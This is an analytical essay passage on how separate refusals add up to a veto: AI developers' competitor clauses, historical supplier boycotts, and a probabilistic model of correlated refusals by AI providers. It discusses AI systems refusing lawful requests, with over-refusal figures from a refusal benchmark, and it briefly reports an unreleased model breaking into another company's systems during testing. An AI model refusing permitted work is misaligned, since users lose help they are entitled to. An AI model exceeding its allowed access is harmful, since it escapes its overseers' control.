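In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we look only at the effects of each shot separately, neither gunman harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

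The argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do it anyway is much weaker when several people use it at once. If four companies sell the same dangerous product and each points to the other three, each is right that refusing alone would be pointless, but together they are responsible for the whole market. This objection has less force when a competitor is willing to sell but hasn't yet done so, because the competitor's sale is still only a prediction.

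Parfit's reasoning also applies to refusals. Ames, Boyd and Castro each made a refusal that would have done little harm by itself, but together they left a man without a lawyer. An AI provider may decline a request because collective restraint could prevent some harm, but that restraint succeeds only if every provider refuses. A provider that uses this argument to show that its refusal isn't pointless therefore can't also excuse the refusal as harmless.

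Refusing can also influence what others do. Glover thought that acts of moral independence help create a climate with weaker social pressure and less reverence for the powerful. A lawyer who turns down a lucrative client may make it easier for a colleague to do the same. This brings consequences back into the argument, but they are hard to predict. The competitor who takes the work may become richer, and others may conclude that acting on scruples loses money.

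### Competitor clauses in AI developers' rules

Frontier providers face George's choice on a larger scale, and two of them have written it into their published rules on safeguards against the gravest harms. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, so relaxing them can mean that the model refuses less.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI classes sufficiently dangerous models as High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, and promises safeguards for each level. A section headed "Marginal risk" deals with a competitor that releases such a model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in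 that area, provided that it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to validate this.

The public notice is valuable because a firm would find it embarrassing to announce that it was being less careful. The other two conditions are less strict than they look. The first condition is easiest to meet in the situation the clause was written for, because a competitor's reckless release has already raised the risk and OpenAI's own relaxation may add little to it. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it still lets the least careful company set the level just above which everybody else may operate.

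Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but by August it was rewriting the document. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI decided to do so because one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during testing and because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

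Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a commitment to pause. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safety procedures. In the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues, much as George's older colleague did, that if one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

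An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay development and deployment because of where its competitors stand. It will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such a model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. This first commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

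So Anthropic commits to holding back where that would probably work, either because it is alone or because the others are restrained too. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind. Like the last lawyer in town, the company has a duty when nobody else would take its place, but its duty is to hold back rather than to act. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

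### Marginal risk

Both sets of rules use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available from other sources. If a textbook already explains how to make a poison, a model that repeats the textbook adds little risk. The comparison is sensible because without it a provider would have to refuse to discuss much of chemistry. It applies the harmlessness argument's idea of a substitute to dangerous uses.

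The result depends on what counts as already available. Suppose, hypothetically, that three companies could each release a certain kind of model, and that the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% if none of them does, 2.0% if one does, 2.1% if two do and 2.2% if all three do. Each company, taking the other two releases for granted, calculates that its own release adds 0.1 percentage points. As with the gunmen, each calculation is correct. But the three contributions add up to 0.3 points, while the releases together add 2.1, so nobody's calculation includes the other 1.8 points.

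A fixed baseline avoids some of this. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's 2026 model can't make OpenAI's own look harmless on that test. Anthropic similarly sets one weapons threshold relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the companies use these baselines to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. When OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, which changes over time.

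Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively lower risks given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the argument depends on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic cannot avoid the risks other companies create, but the companies could collectively avoid them, and Anthropic's models are among the "other AI systems" in every other company's analysis.

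Anthropic has put some checks on this reasoning. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high absolute risk and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must publish how it compares itself with competitors, what benefit it sees in continuing and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they provide no information about what its competitors would do if it stopped.

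### Each company can cite the others

If OpenAI may relax a safeguard because of Anthropic, and Anthropic may go ahead because of OpenAI, both can follow their rules while the industry becomes less careful. This can happen without bad faith if each company expects the others to go ahead and then acts as they expect. Glover's problem of keeping the argument esoteric does not arise here, because the companies have published it.

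Defenders of Anthropic's change reply that the earlier promise was less firm than people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. A critic replying to the post on the forum LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment massive, and said that Anthropic could have made the condition explicit from the beginning. The critic has the stronger argument, because a power to revise a promise is different from a stated exception to it, particularly for competitors and employees who rely on the promise.

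*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, offers a more practical defence. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to reach that finding. A conditional rule that produces honest risk assessments might protect the public better than a strict one that encourages a company to overlook risks. Whether it does depends on how candid the new assessments are.

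Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also relies on the power of example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy good practices because staff, customers and journalists reward them. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always then become more interested in the practice. This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from someone who has an interest in believing it. It also covers practices that are fairly easy to copy, whereas a long pause is not. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is competing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and thereby pushes others to compete on both.

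In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, he called the delay significant given the competition and said the company might extend it if it was unhappy with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The policy didn't require competitors to do the same first, so the "someone else will" argument evidently doesn't settle every decision, even for a company that has adopted it. But six weeks is a short time, and Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are not enough and wants legally enforceable standards for all frontier developers. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People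 must remain in control of the future* on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

Shared standards would answer the argument that refusing is pointless, because a company that held back would no longer lose the business to a less careful one. They would also remove the substitutes that make a refusal harmless. In the same statement, OpenAI praises competition for giving people choice, and a user whose lawful request one company has wrongly refused depends on that choice. If every provider refuses to help make a biological weapon, which nobody may lawfully have, little is lost unless the same filters also stop a vaccine researcher. Anthropic reduces this loss, perhaps intentionally, by exempting some trusted users from its filters. Such exemptions would matter much more if the researcher had no other company to ask.

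## What happened when most suppliers refused

Nobody has recorded every AI provider permanently refusing the same lawful request, but in other fields there have been times when most suppliers of a lawful service refused to provide it. Doctors have done so over executions in California and abortions in Italy, large American law firms over cases against the Trump administration, and payment companies over adult video games. The evidence is uneven, since Italy publishes detailed yearly statistics while most of what outsiders know about the law firms comes from interviews. All four cases attracted attention because somebody lost out, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

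### Anaesthetists and an execution in California

In February 2006 California was about to execute Michael Morales with three drugs: a barbiturate to make him unconscious, a drug to paralyse him and a drug to stop his heart. His lawyers pointed to state records suggesting that at least six prisoners may have been conscious when given the later drugs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman*, federal judge Jeremy Fogel let the state either use the barbiturate alone or have a medically qualified person confirm that Morales was unconscious before giving the other drugs. The state chose the second option.

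California first proposed the warden of San Quentin prison. A spokesman for the state's attorney general conceded that the warden was qualified only by a layperson's standard, Human Rights Watch recounted, and the judge rejected him. The prison department then found two anaesthetists. They withdrew on the eve of the execution, after an appeals court ruling that they thought might require them to intervene personally, New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported. They called this "ethically unacceptable" in a statement quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty years since the last scheduled execution in California*.

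The death warrant would expire at 11:59 on Tuesday night. The state fell back on the barbiturate alone, but the judge required a medical professional to inject it. Officials could not find a doctor, nurse or anyone else licensed to inject medicines who would do so, according to the Associated Press' *California delays execution* (2006), and they postponed the execution indefinitely. A new warrant was far from certain. JURIST's *California execution delayed after doctors refuse to participate over ethics concerns* (2006) noted that the judge who had sentenced Morales had joined his request for clemency.

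California has not executed anyone in the twenty years since. The refusals explain the first delay much better than the rest of that time, when lawsuits over the drugs continued and, in 2019, the governor suspended executions. With a few more weeks, the state might have found someone, since it had found two anaesthetists within days of the judge's order. The refusals acted as a veto that night because time was short and the judge's conditions ruled out anyone without medical training.

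### Gynaecologists and abortion in Italy

Italian law has allowed abortion in the first ninety days of pregnancy since 1978, and public hospitals provide it free. Health workers can opt out by written declaration, without giving reasons. Objecting doctors do not have to refer a woman to a colleague and may refuse to sign the certificate she normally needs before a hospital will treat her. Regional governments must still ensure access, if necessary by bringing in staff from elsewhere.

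In 2023, 57.1% of Italian gynaecologists objected to performing abortions, down from 60.5% a year earlier, according to *Numeri stabili ma trend in movimento* (2026), a summary of official figures by AOGOI, an association of hospital gynaecologists. The share was 91.7% in Molise, a small southern region, 78.6% in Sicily and 73.7% in the northern province of Bolzano.

Italy's health ministry (Ministero della Salute) denies that objectors are the problem. Its yearly report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (2026), shows that the number of non-objecting gynaecologists rose from 1,408 in 2014 to 1,900 in 2023, while abortions fell by almost a third. The average non-objector now performs 0.8 abortions a week. The share of abortions performed within 14 days of the certificate rose from 59.6% in 2011 to 80.4%. In Molise, where more than nine gynaecologists in ten object,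 it was 91.5%, the highest in the country.

Molise does well on this measure partly because it relies on pills, which need no surgical team. Drugs accounted for 81.6% of its abortions. Nationally, 90.3% of abortions by the main drug method took place within two weeks, against 66.3% of those by suction, the usual surgical method. The few willing doctors in Molise were also busy, averaging 5.9 abortions a week each.

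But 25.6% of Molise residents who had an abortion had it in another region, compared with 5.4% for Italy as a whole. In Basilicata, also in the south, the share was 38.0%. Some of these women had probably moved away to study without changing their official address, or lived closer to a hospital across the regional border. Women also travelled into Basilicata, where 26.8% of the abortions performed were for women from other regions. The ministry also counts waiting times from the certificate, so they omit any time a woman spends looking for a doctor who will sign it.

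In 2012 the Italian Committee for Bioethics, which advises the government, argued that conscientious objection to abortion was unrelated to waiting times. It compared 2006 with 2009 and found that the share of objectors had risen from 69.2% to 70.7% while more women had obtained an abortion within two weeks. Bo, Zotti and Charrier (2017) made the same comparison for 2009 and 2013 in *The no correlation argument*. They found that the share of objectors fell slightly and waiting times improved, as one would expect if objectors caused delay, so comparing two selected years can support either conclusion.

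An earlier study by the same researchers, *Conscientious objection and waiting time for voluntary abortion in Italy* (2015), used official data from 13 regions for 1997 to 2011 to estimate how much extra work objection created for the remaining doctors, and whether waits tended to lengthen as that burden grew. In seven regions, fewer women obtained an abortion within 14 days as the burden grew, but the relationship was statistically significant only in Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany. *The impact of conscientious objection on voluntary abortion in Italy* (Charrier, Bo and colleagues, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found the expected pattern in 13 regions, five of them significant. These correlations cannot rule out other causes, and the 2017 article says that the real effect of objection on access is unknown.

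The best available estimate comes from Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini (2020), *The impact of gynecologists’ conscientious objection on abortion access*. They studied Italy's regions from 2002 to 2016, using about a million individual abortion records. They compared each region with itself over time, in a way that removes the influence of lasting regional differences and nationwide trends. They also adjusted for income, religious attendance, female unemployment and other factors.

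When the share of objecting gynaecologists rose by ten percentage points, the net outflow of women seeking abortions rose by 2.1 points, from an average of 3% to 5.1%. After the researchers accounted for women who travel to give birth, and so might prefer hospitals elsewhere, the increase was about 1.5 points. It was roughly 3 points in the poorest regions and indistinguishable from zero in regions where average income exceeded about €31,000.

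The results on waiting are less clear. When the share of gynaecologists who objected was ten points higher, the share of abortions performed more than four weeks after the certificate was 0.6 points higher. The estimated fall in abortions within two weeks was statistically significant for objecting anaesthetists, at about 3 points, but not for gynaecologists. A surgical abortion generally needs a team, so a willing gynaecologist may be unable to perform one if nobody will give the anaesthetic.

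Italy's official abortion records omit women who gave up, went abroad or had an illegal abortion. A few of these missing cases appear in interviews. In *Gestational age limits for abortion and cross‐border reproductive care in Europe*, an Italian woman in her late forties describes losing three weeks to doctors who gave her the run-around and about three more before she found a non-objecting doctor. By then she had passed the twelfth week. Worldcrunch reported that one hospital's abortion service was still faltering, according to local activists, more than six months after its only non-objecting gynaecologist resigned. For women who relied on that hospital, one resignation could matter more than the national number of objectors.

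### Law firms after the executive orders

In spring 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large American law firms. According to *Advocacy Groups Fear Trump Pressure Will Force Big Law Into Civil Rights Retreat* (Palma, 2025), he directed federal agencies to suspend security clearances and to review or end contracts with WilmerHale, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and Paul, Weiss. Some firms sued. ProPublica counted nine firms, among them Paul, Weiss, that instead made deals including free legal work.

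Large law firms had long worked free of charge for groups that sue the government. Reason's *Law Firms Take Fewer Pro Bono Clients After Trump's Unconstitutional Orders* (2025) summarises a Reuters investigation, which concluded that dozens of major firms had scaled back free work, diversity initiatives and litigation that might bring them into conflict with the administration. Reuters interviewed more than 60 lawyers, contacted more than 70 nonprofits and analysed millions of court records. Fourteen civil rights groups said that firms they relied on were hesitating, turning them down or insisting on secrecy.

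Those fourteen groups may have been the ones with most reason to complain, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of refusal. No one appears to have counted the people who went without a lawyer as a result. The investigation does show that firms which used to help became harder to engage.

Some firms pulled back before the orders. The National Police Accountability Project, which sues over alleged police abuse, told ProPublica that a top firm helping it prepare a case stopped attending planning calls as soon as Trump won the election in November 2024. That firm later made a deal. Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'* quotes the head of another nonprofit who also dated the unease to the weeks after the election. ProPublica reported that groups were still feeling the effect even though Trump had issued no new orders against firms since April. A columnist in Bloomberg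 Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* guessed that firms no order had named were also avoiding cases against the administration, so as not to become targets. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because a firm that declines out of fear has good reason to give a different explanation.

The groups took some of the cases themselves. In April 2025 the Texas Civil Rights Project asked its usual firms to help dozens of people arrested in the immigration crackdown. They all declined, so its own lawyers took the cases. But staff lawyers can take only so many cases, and a small charity cannot match a large firm's money and staff. Secret help from firms is also a poor substitute, because the next client has no way of knowing which firms are still willing.

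Wendel found little evidence that American lawyers tend to refuse the same clients, except among white lawyers in the South in the 1950s and 1960s. The firms in 2025 are a second exception. Fear of the government was enough to make them refuse the same clients, whether or not their lawyers agreed about immigration or the police.

### Card networks and adult games

Steam, run by Valve, is the dominant online shop for computer games, and itch.io is a smaller one that many independent and student developers use. In July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout, which objected to games depicting rape and incest, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Mastercard, Visa, Paysafe, Discover and the Japanese card company JCB, according to Bounding Into Comics' *Valve Fires Back After Mastercard Denies Role In Steam Adult Content Purge*. Steam then changed its rules to require developers to comply with the standards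 of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*.

Steam removed some adult games on about 16 July. Later that month itch.io, citing the same pressure, hid adult games from its search results and removed some. A game design teacher interviewed in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* said the hidden games included some that had no sexual content and only dealt with difficult subjects. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) reported that by August itch.io was restoring free adult games to its search. Developers who charged for their games had more trouble because they needed a payment company to sell them.

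Mastercard denied responsibility. GamingOnLinux reported that Valve replied that Mastercard had communicated with payment processors and their acquiring banks, which handle a shop's card payments. The processors then contacted Valve, which told them that its policy since 2018 had been to distribute games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this, citing Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

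If Valve's account is right, no company in the chain had to take the decision alone. Mastercard could say it hadn't banned any game, the processors could say they were following Mastercard's rule, and Valve could say it needed processors. A developer who wanted to appeal would have struggled to find anyone able and willing to change the outcome. Valve had an obvious reason to give way over a few games, because falling out with its processors would have risked the sales of all its games, most of which nobody objected to.

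The evidence of an effect is the weakest of the four cases. Reports show that games disappeared or became hard to find, but not how many players gave up or how much income developers lost. Players could presumably find some of the games elsewhere, but a developer who moved to another shop that accepted Mastercard would face the same rule.

### Why some refusals cut off access and others did not

| Case | Who refused | What made refusals coincide | What remained |
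|---|---|---|---|
| Execution in California, 2006 | Two anaesthetists, then every licensed person the state could reach | Medical ethics and a new court ruling | Nothing before the warrant expired |
| Abortion in Italy, 2023 | 57.1% of gynaecologists, 91.7% in Molise | Conscience, and perhaps career pressure | Willing doctors, pills, travel |
| Cases against the US government, 2025 | Dozens of large firms, to varying degrees | Fear of retaliation | Groups' own lawyers, secret help |
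| Adult games, 2025 | Processors serving Steam and itch.io | A card network's rule and a campaign | Free distribution, other outlets for some games |

The evidence does not identify a particular share of refusers at which access failed. Autorino and colleagues assumed that each additional objector has the same effect, so their main estimate could not reveal a threshold even if Italy had one. Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Quotas*, an article proposing limits on the number of objectors, cites a 1998 survey in which 31% of 131 British trainees objected to abortion in the first trimester, yet it describes access in England as generally uncompromised. It describes access in Portugal the same way, where an estimate cited by Autorino and colleagues puts the share of gynaecologists who refuse at 80%.

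If both claims about Portugal are roughly right, most doctors there refuse to perform abortions, but women can still get them. One reason may be that Portuguese doctors who object must refer the woman to somebody else, as in England and Norway, while those in Italy can send her away without a referral. Both claims are imprecise, so this explanation is tentative.

The percentage of suppliers who refuse also does not show how much the willing ones can do. In a region with two hundred gynaecologists, 90% refusing leaves twenty, who could probably meet demand if the region spread them sensibly among its hospitals. In a hospital with four, three refusals leave one doctor, who may fall ill or resign. The Italian ministry's national average of 0.8 abortions a week therefore does not show whether a woman in a particular town can get one. The ministry also reports that about a tenth of non-objectors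 in hospitals that provide abortions perform none, so counting every non-objector overstates the number of substitutes.

People who found another route usually had money, time or expertise of their own. Objection in Italy had its clearest effect in poorer regions, where people could least afford to travel. The Texas group had lawyers on its staff, which someone who had just been arrested would not have. California had the resources of a state government but still failed to find another route, because it had hours rather than weeks.

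The refusals also differed in how freely people made them. Italian doctors decide individually, but Autorino and colleagues mention that they may object partly because those who don't can end up doing little besides abortions. In 2016, 71% of Italian gynaecologists objected to performing abortions, although only 27.5% of Italians attended a place of worship weekly. California's anaesthetists also decided for themselves, but their profession's main American association holds that doctors should not take part in executions. The law firms acted under a threat from outside. According to Valve, the payment processors applied a rule that came with access to the card network.

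Access can change faster when one firm's rule causes the refusals than when many individuals refuse separately. Italian objectors change their minds, retire or are replaced one at a time, and their national share fell by 3.4 points in 2023. Steam altered its rules in a day. A refusal that one powerful firm imposes on many others can end just as quickly, but people who depend on the service get little warning and cannot reduce their risk by using several suppliers, because all of them follow the same rule.

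### What carries over to AI providers

The game shops are the closest comparison, because the makers of applications that run on another company's model depend on that company much as Valve depends on its payment processors. A user refused by several of these applications may never learn whose decision it was. The applications' makers may not know either, or may not want to risk losing access to the model by arguing over one unpopular use.

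The law firms' experience suggests that an industry with few suppliers is easier to pressure. A government had to frighten or persuade dozens of large firms before its opponents noticed a shortage of lawyers, and even then some firms kept helping them. It would have to press only a handful of AI companies. Those companies need not agree with the government or with each other, since a shared fear of losing contracts or facing investigations would be enough. An AI company could also find it harder than a law firm to keep helping the government's opponents in secret, because its model would have to answer ordinary users, who could publish its answers.

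Italy is a less reliable guide to AI, mainly because doctors have limited hours. As more of them refuse, the rest get busier and women wait longer or travel further. An AI provider that accepts requests its competitors decline can usually serve many more people without a queue, though its computing power is limited. One willing and capable provider might be enough for a whole country if people can reach it and know it is willing. Access to AI may therefore stay good as refusals spread, then fail suddenly when the last such provider also refuses.

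Execution by lethal injection resembles the hardest AI tasks in that few candidates qualify. The judge required a medical licence, which reduced millions of possible helpers to those with a particular skill, and professional ethics discouraged nearly all of them from taking part. If only the most capable models can do a job, every less capable model is in the warden's position, available and perhaps willing but not good enough. But an execution needs one person on one night, while most people who ask an AI system for help can try again the next day.

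Italian law also provides a safeguard that AI users lack. However badly they perform, regional governments have a legal duty to ensure that women can get an abortion, and courts or international bodies can hold the state to it. The European Committee of Social Rights has twice found Italy in breach of its obligations over access. Nobody has a comparable duty to find an AI provider for someone whose lawful request every provider has declined. Providers could still easily copy the Portuguese duty to refer. If they told users plainly that their system will not do something and that the request may be lawful, users could at least look elsewhere without repeatedly rewording the question.

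## Calculating when separate refusals add up to a veto

In Italy, the share of gynaecologists who refuse abortions was a poor guide to whether women could get one. For AI, more depends on how many providers there are and how often they refuse the same requests. The calculation below shows how these two factors combine and why adding providers can help much less than expected. The refusal rates in the AI examples are invented.

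### Providers who decide independently

Suppose N providers can do a certain kind of lawful work, and each refuses a request of that kind with probability p. If they decide independently, so that one refusal doesn't change the probability of another, the chance of joint refusal, in which every provider declines, is p^N.

With four providers and p = 0.2, the first provider refuses 200 of 1,000 requests on average. The second refuses 40 of those, the third 8 of the 40, and the fourth 1.6 of the 8. So the chance that all four refuse is 0.16%. With eight providers it is less than three in a million.

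"Someone else will take it" sounds safe because people assume that lawyers refuse independently of one another. Ames assumed this when she turned away the man facing eviction, but Boyd and Castro found him abhorrent for the same reason she did.

### Adding correlation

The correlation r measures how closely two yes-or-no decisions match. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. If each provider has a probability p of refusing a request, then after one refuses, the probability that another will refuse is p + r(1 − p). If p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, one refusal raises the chance of another from 20% to 60%.

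With three or more providers, r alone doesn't determine the chance that all of them refuse, so the calculation needs another assumption. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the probability of refusal varies from request to request and follows a beta distribution. Some requests are refused by nearly every provider and others by hardly any. A user doesn't know at first which kind she has, and each refusal is evidence that other providers are likely to refuse it too.

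Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, derive the chance of one more "yes" after a run of them. Applied to refusals, their result gives a simple procedure:

1. Work out s = (1 − r)/r.
2. After k refusals, the chance that the next provider also refuses is (ps + k)/(s + k).
3. Multiply these chances together for k = 0 up to k = N − 1.

The quantity s acts like a number of imaginary answers that the user has already seen, of which ps were refusals. Each real refusal adds one to both counts. When r is high, s is small, so a few real refusals outweigh the imaginary answers. When r is 0, the formula for s divides by zero, and the chance of joint refusal is p^N.

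With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, s is 1 and ps is 0.2. The four chances are:

- first provider: 0.2/1 = 20%
- second provider: 1.2/2 = 60%
- third provider: 2.2/3 = 73%
- fourth provider: 3.2/4 = 80%

Their product is 0.0704, so about 7% of requests are refused by all four providers. That is 44 times the rate if the providers refused independently, although each provider refuses as often as before.

| Correlation r | Four providers: all refuse | Equivalent independent providers | Eight providers: all refuse | Equivalent independent providers |
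|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 4.00 | 0.0003% | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 3.02 | 0.05% | 4.75 |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 2.29 | 0.6% | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 7.0% | 1.65 | 4.1% | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 1.10 | 16% | 1.14 |

At a correlation of r = 0.5, doubling the number of providers from four to eight lowers the chance that all of them refuse from 7.0% to 4.1%, while keeping four providers and halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers it to 2.5%. The advantage reverses when the correlation is already low. Starting from r = 0.25, adding four providers lowers the chance to 0.6%, while halving the correlation again lowers it only to 1.0%. So new providers help most when the existing ones already disagree. If the existing ones all decline much the same things, a user gains more from one provider with a different policy than from several that copy the usual one.

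Even a large number of providers can't fully make up for a high correlation. At r = 0.5, a hundred providers would unanimously refuse about 0.55% of requests, more than three times the share for four independent providers.

### Equivalent independent providers

The table also gives the number of independent providers that would produce the same chance of joint refusal. The formula is ln P / ln p, where P is the chance that all refuse and ln is the natural logarithm. At r = 0.5, four providers give about as much protection against joint refusal as 1.65 independent ones, and eight give about as much as 2.0.

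*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses a related measure. It divides the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate that independent decisions would produce, so a ratio of 1 means no excess. The ratio is good for detecting correlation but a confusing guide to how many people lose out. At r = 0.5 it is 44 for four providers and about 16,000 for eight, even though users are better off with eight. The equivalent number of providers moves in the right direction.

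Hiring provides real figures to apply this calculation to. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on computer games. The algorithms didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers treat this as rejection because a person is unlikely to look at those applications. Among people who made four applications, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who made ten.

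If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, the chance of four rejections out of four would have been about 3%, and of ten out of ten about 0.02%. By the formula, four applications were worth about 2.6 independent ones, and ten were worth about 3.7. These numbers are rough because they apply the overall rejection rate to every position, while the researchers' baseline uses each position's rate. The researchers also found that rejections coincided more than independence would predict.

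The same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Companies that hire separately can evidently disagree a good deal about the same person. The two datasets also differ in the kinds of job and what counted as success, among other things, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole gap.

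In a simulation, the researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when applicants applied only to a random selection of plausible positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A job-seeker can make 25 applications, but a person with a hard request for an AI system may have only three or four places to send it.

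### The same correlation can hide different outcomes

The 7% figure depends on the beta-binomial assumption as well as on p and r. Hisakado and colleagues plotted several distributions that had the same average and pairwise correlation but very different shapes. One of them, a binomial distribution with an extra group of cases in which everybody says yes, matters a lot for refusals. The table below compares it with the beta-binomial model and a third pattern. In all three, each provider refuses 20% of requests and any two providers' refusals have a correlation of 0.5.

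| Pattern of refusals | Two providers: both refuse | Four: all refuse | Eight: all refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 12% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Every provider always refuses one request in nine, and each independently refuses 10% of the rest | 12% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Each provider independently refuses 60% of one-third of requests, and none of the rest | 12% | 4.3% | 0.6% |

Comparing providers only in pairs would not distinguish these patterns. But in the second pattern new providers help only if they break with the common rule, while in the third they help a lot. To find out which pattern is closer to the truth, researchers have to send the same requests to every provider and count how often all of them refuse.

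The hiring figures suggest that the beta-binomial model can underestimate the rate of total rejection. With p = 0.418 and a correlation a little over 0.2, the model reproduces the 10% rate for people who sent four applications. With the same values, it predicts about 2.5% for people who sent ten, but the actual rate was 4%. This is weak evidence, because only 522 people sent exactly ten applications and they may differ from those who sent four. But a gap like this would be expected if some applicants were nearly always rejected.

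*Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* makes a more basic objection. Using the model for a finite group means assuming that the group could be part of an endless sequence of similar decisions and that a beta distribution describes how the underlying chance varies. Nobody can verify either assumption, which is a particular problem with AI, where the whole group may be four named companies.

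Average refusal rates can also hide large differences between requests. Suppose every provider refuses 7% of requests about network security. An administrator asking how to configure a firewall may almost never be refused, while someone testing whether an old hospital device can be broken into may almost always be. We can't judge whether 7% is acceptable without knowing which requests are refused.

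Providers don't all refuse at the same rate either, so a single p is a simplification. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test using biological research prompts, models from companies other than Anthropic refused anywhere from 0.1% to 94.6% of the time. Still, the most permissive provider's refusal rate is an upper limit on how often all of them refuse. If one of four capable providers refuses only 2% of requests of some kind, all four will refuse at most 2%, however similar the other three are. The user's access then depends almost entirely on that one company, which may change its policy, raise its prices or go out of business.

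### The user who gives up

So far the user has been tireless, asking every provider until one agrees or none is left. Many people will stop sooner. Take 1,000 users with one request each, the same four providers, p = 0.2 and r = 0.5:

| Providers asked | Users with nothing but refusals, r = 0.5 | Users with nothing but refusals, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 88 | 8 |
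| 4 | 70 | 1.6 |

If everyone gives up after two refusals, 120 users go without help. Every provider would have refused 70 of them, but the other 50 had a willing provider they never asked. The refusals those 50 received were not vetoes, because help was available, though the users may never learn that.

After two refusals, a user would have a 41% chance of getting help from one of the remaining two providers, compared with 96% if the providers' decisions were independent. Giving up early is therefore more reasonable when refusals are correlated, though sometimes one of the remaining providers would have helped.

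Real users don't all stop at the same point. Let t be the chance that a user tries another provider after a refusal. With four providers, the chance of ending with nothing is

P1(1 − t) + P2·t(1 − t) + P3·t²(1 − t) + P4·t³,

where P1 is the chance that the first provider refuses, P2 the chance that the first two do, and so on. If t is 0.5, then 15.0% of users end with nothing at r = 0.5, and 11.1% do so when refusals are independent. The gap is small because half of the users whom the first provider refuses never ask anyone else. For impatient users, what matters most is how often the provider they start with refuses, and the rest of the market hardly comes into it.

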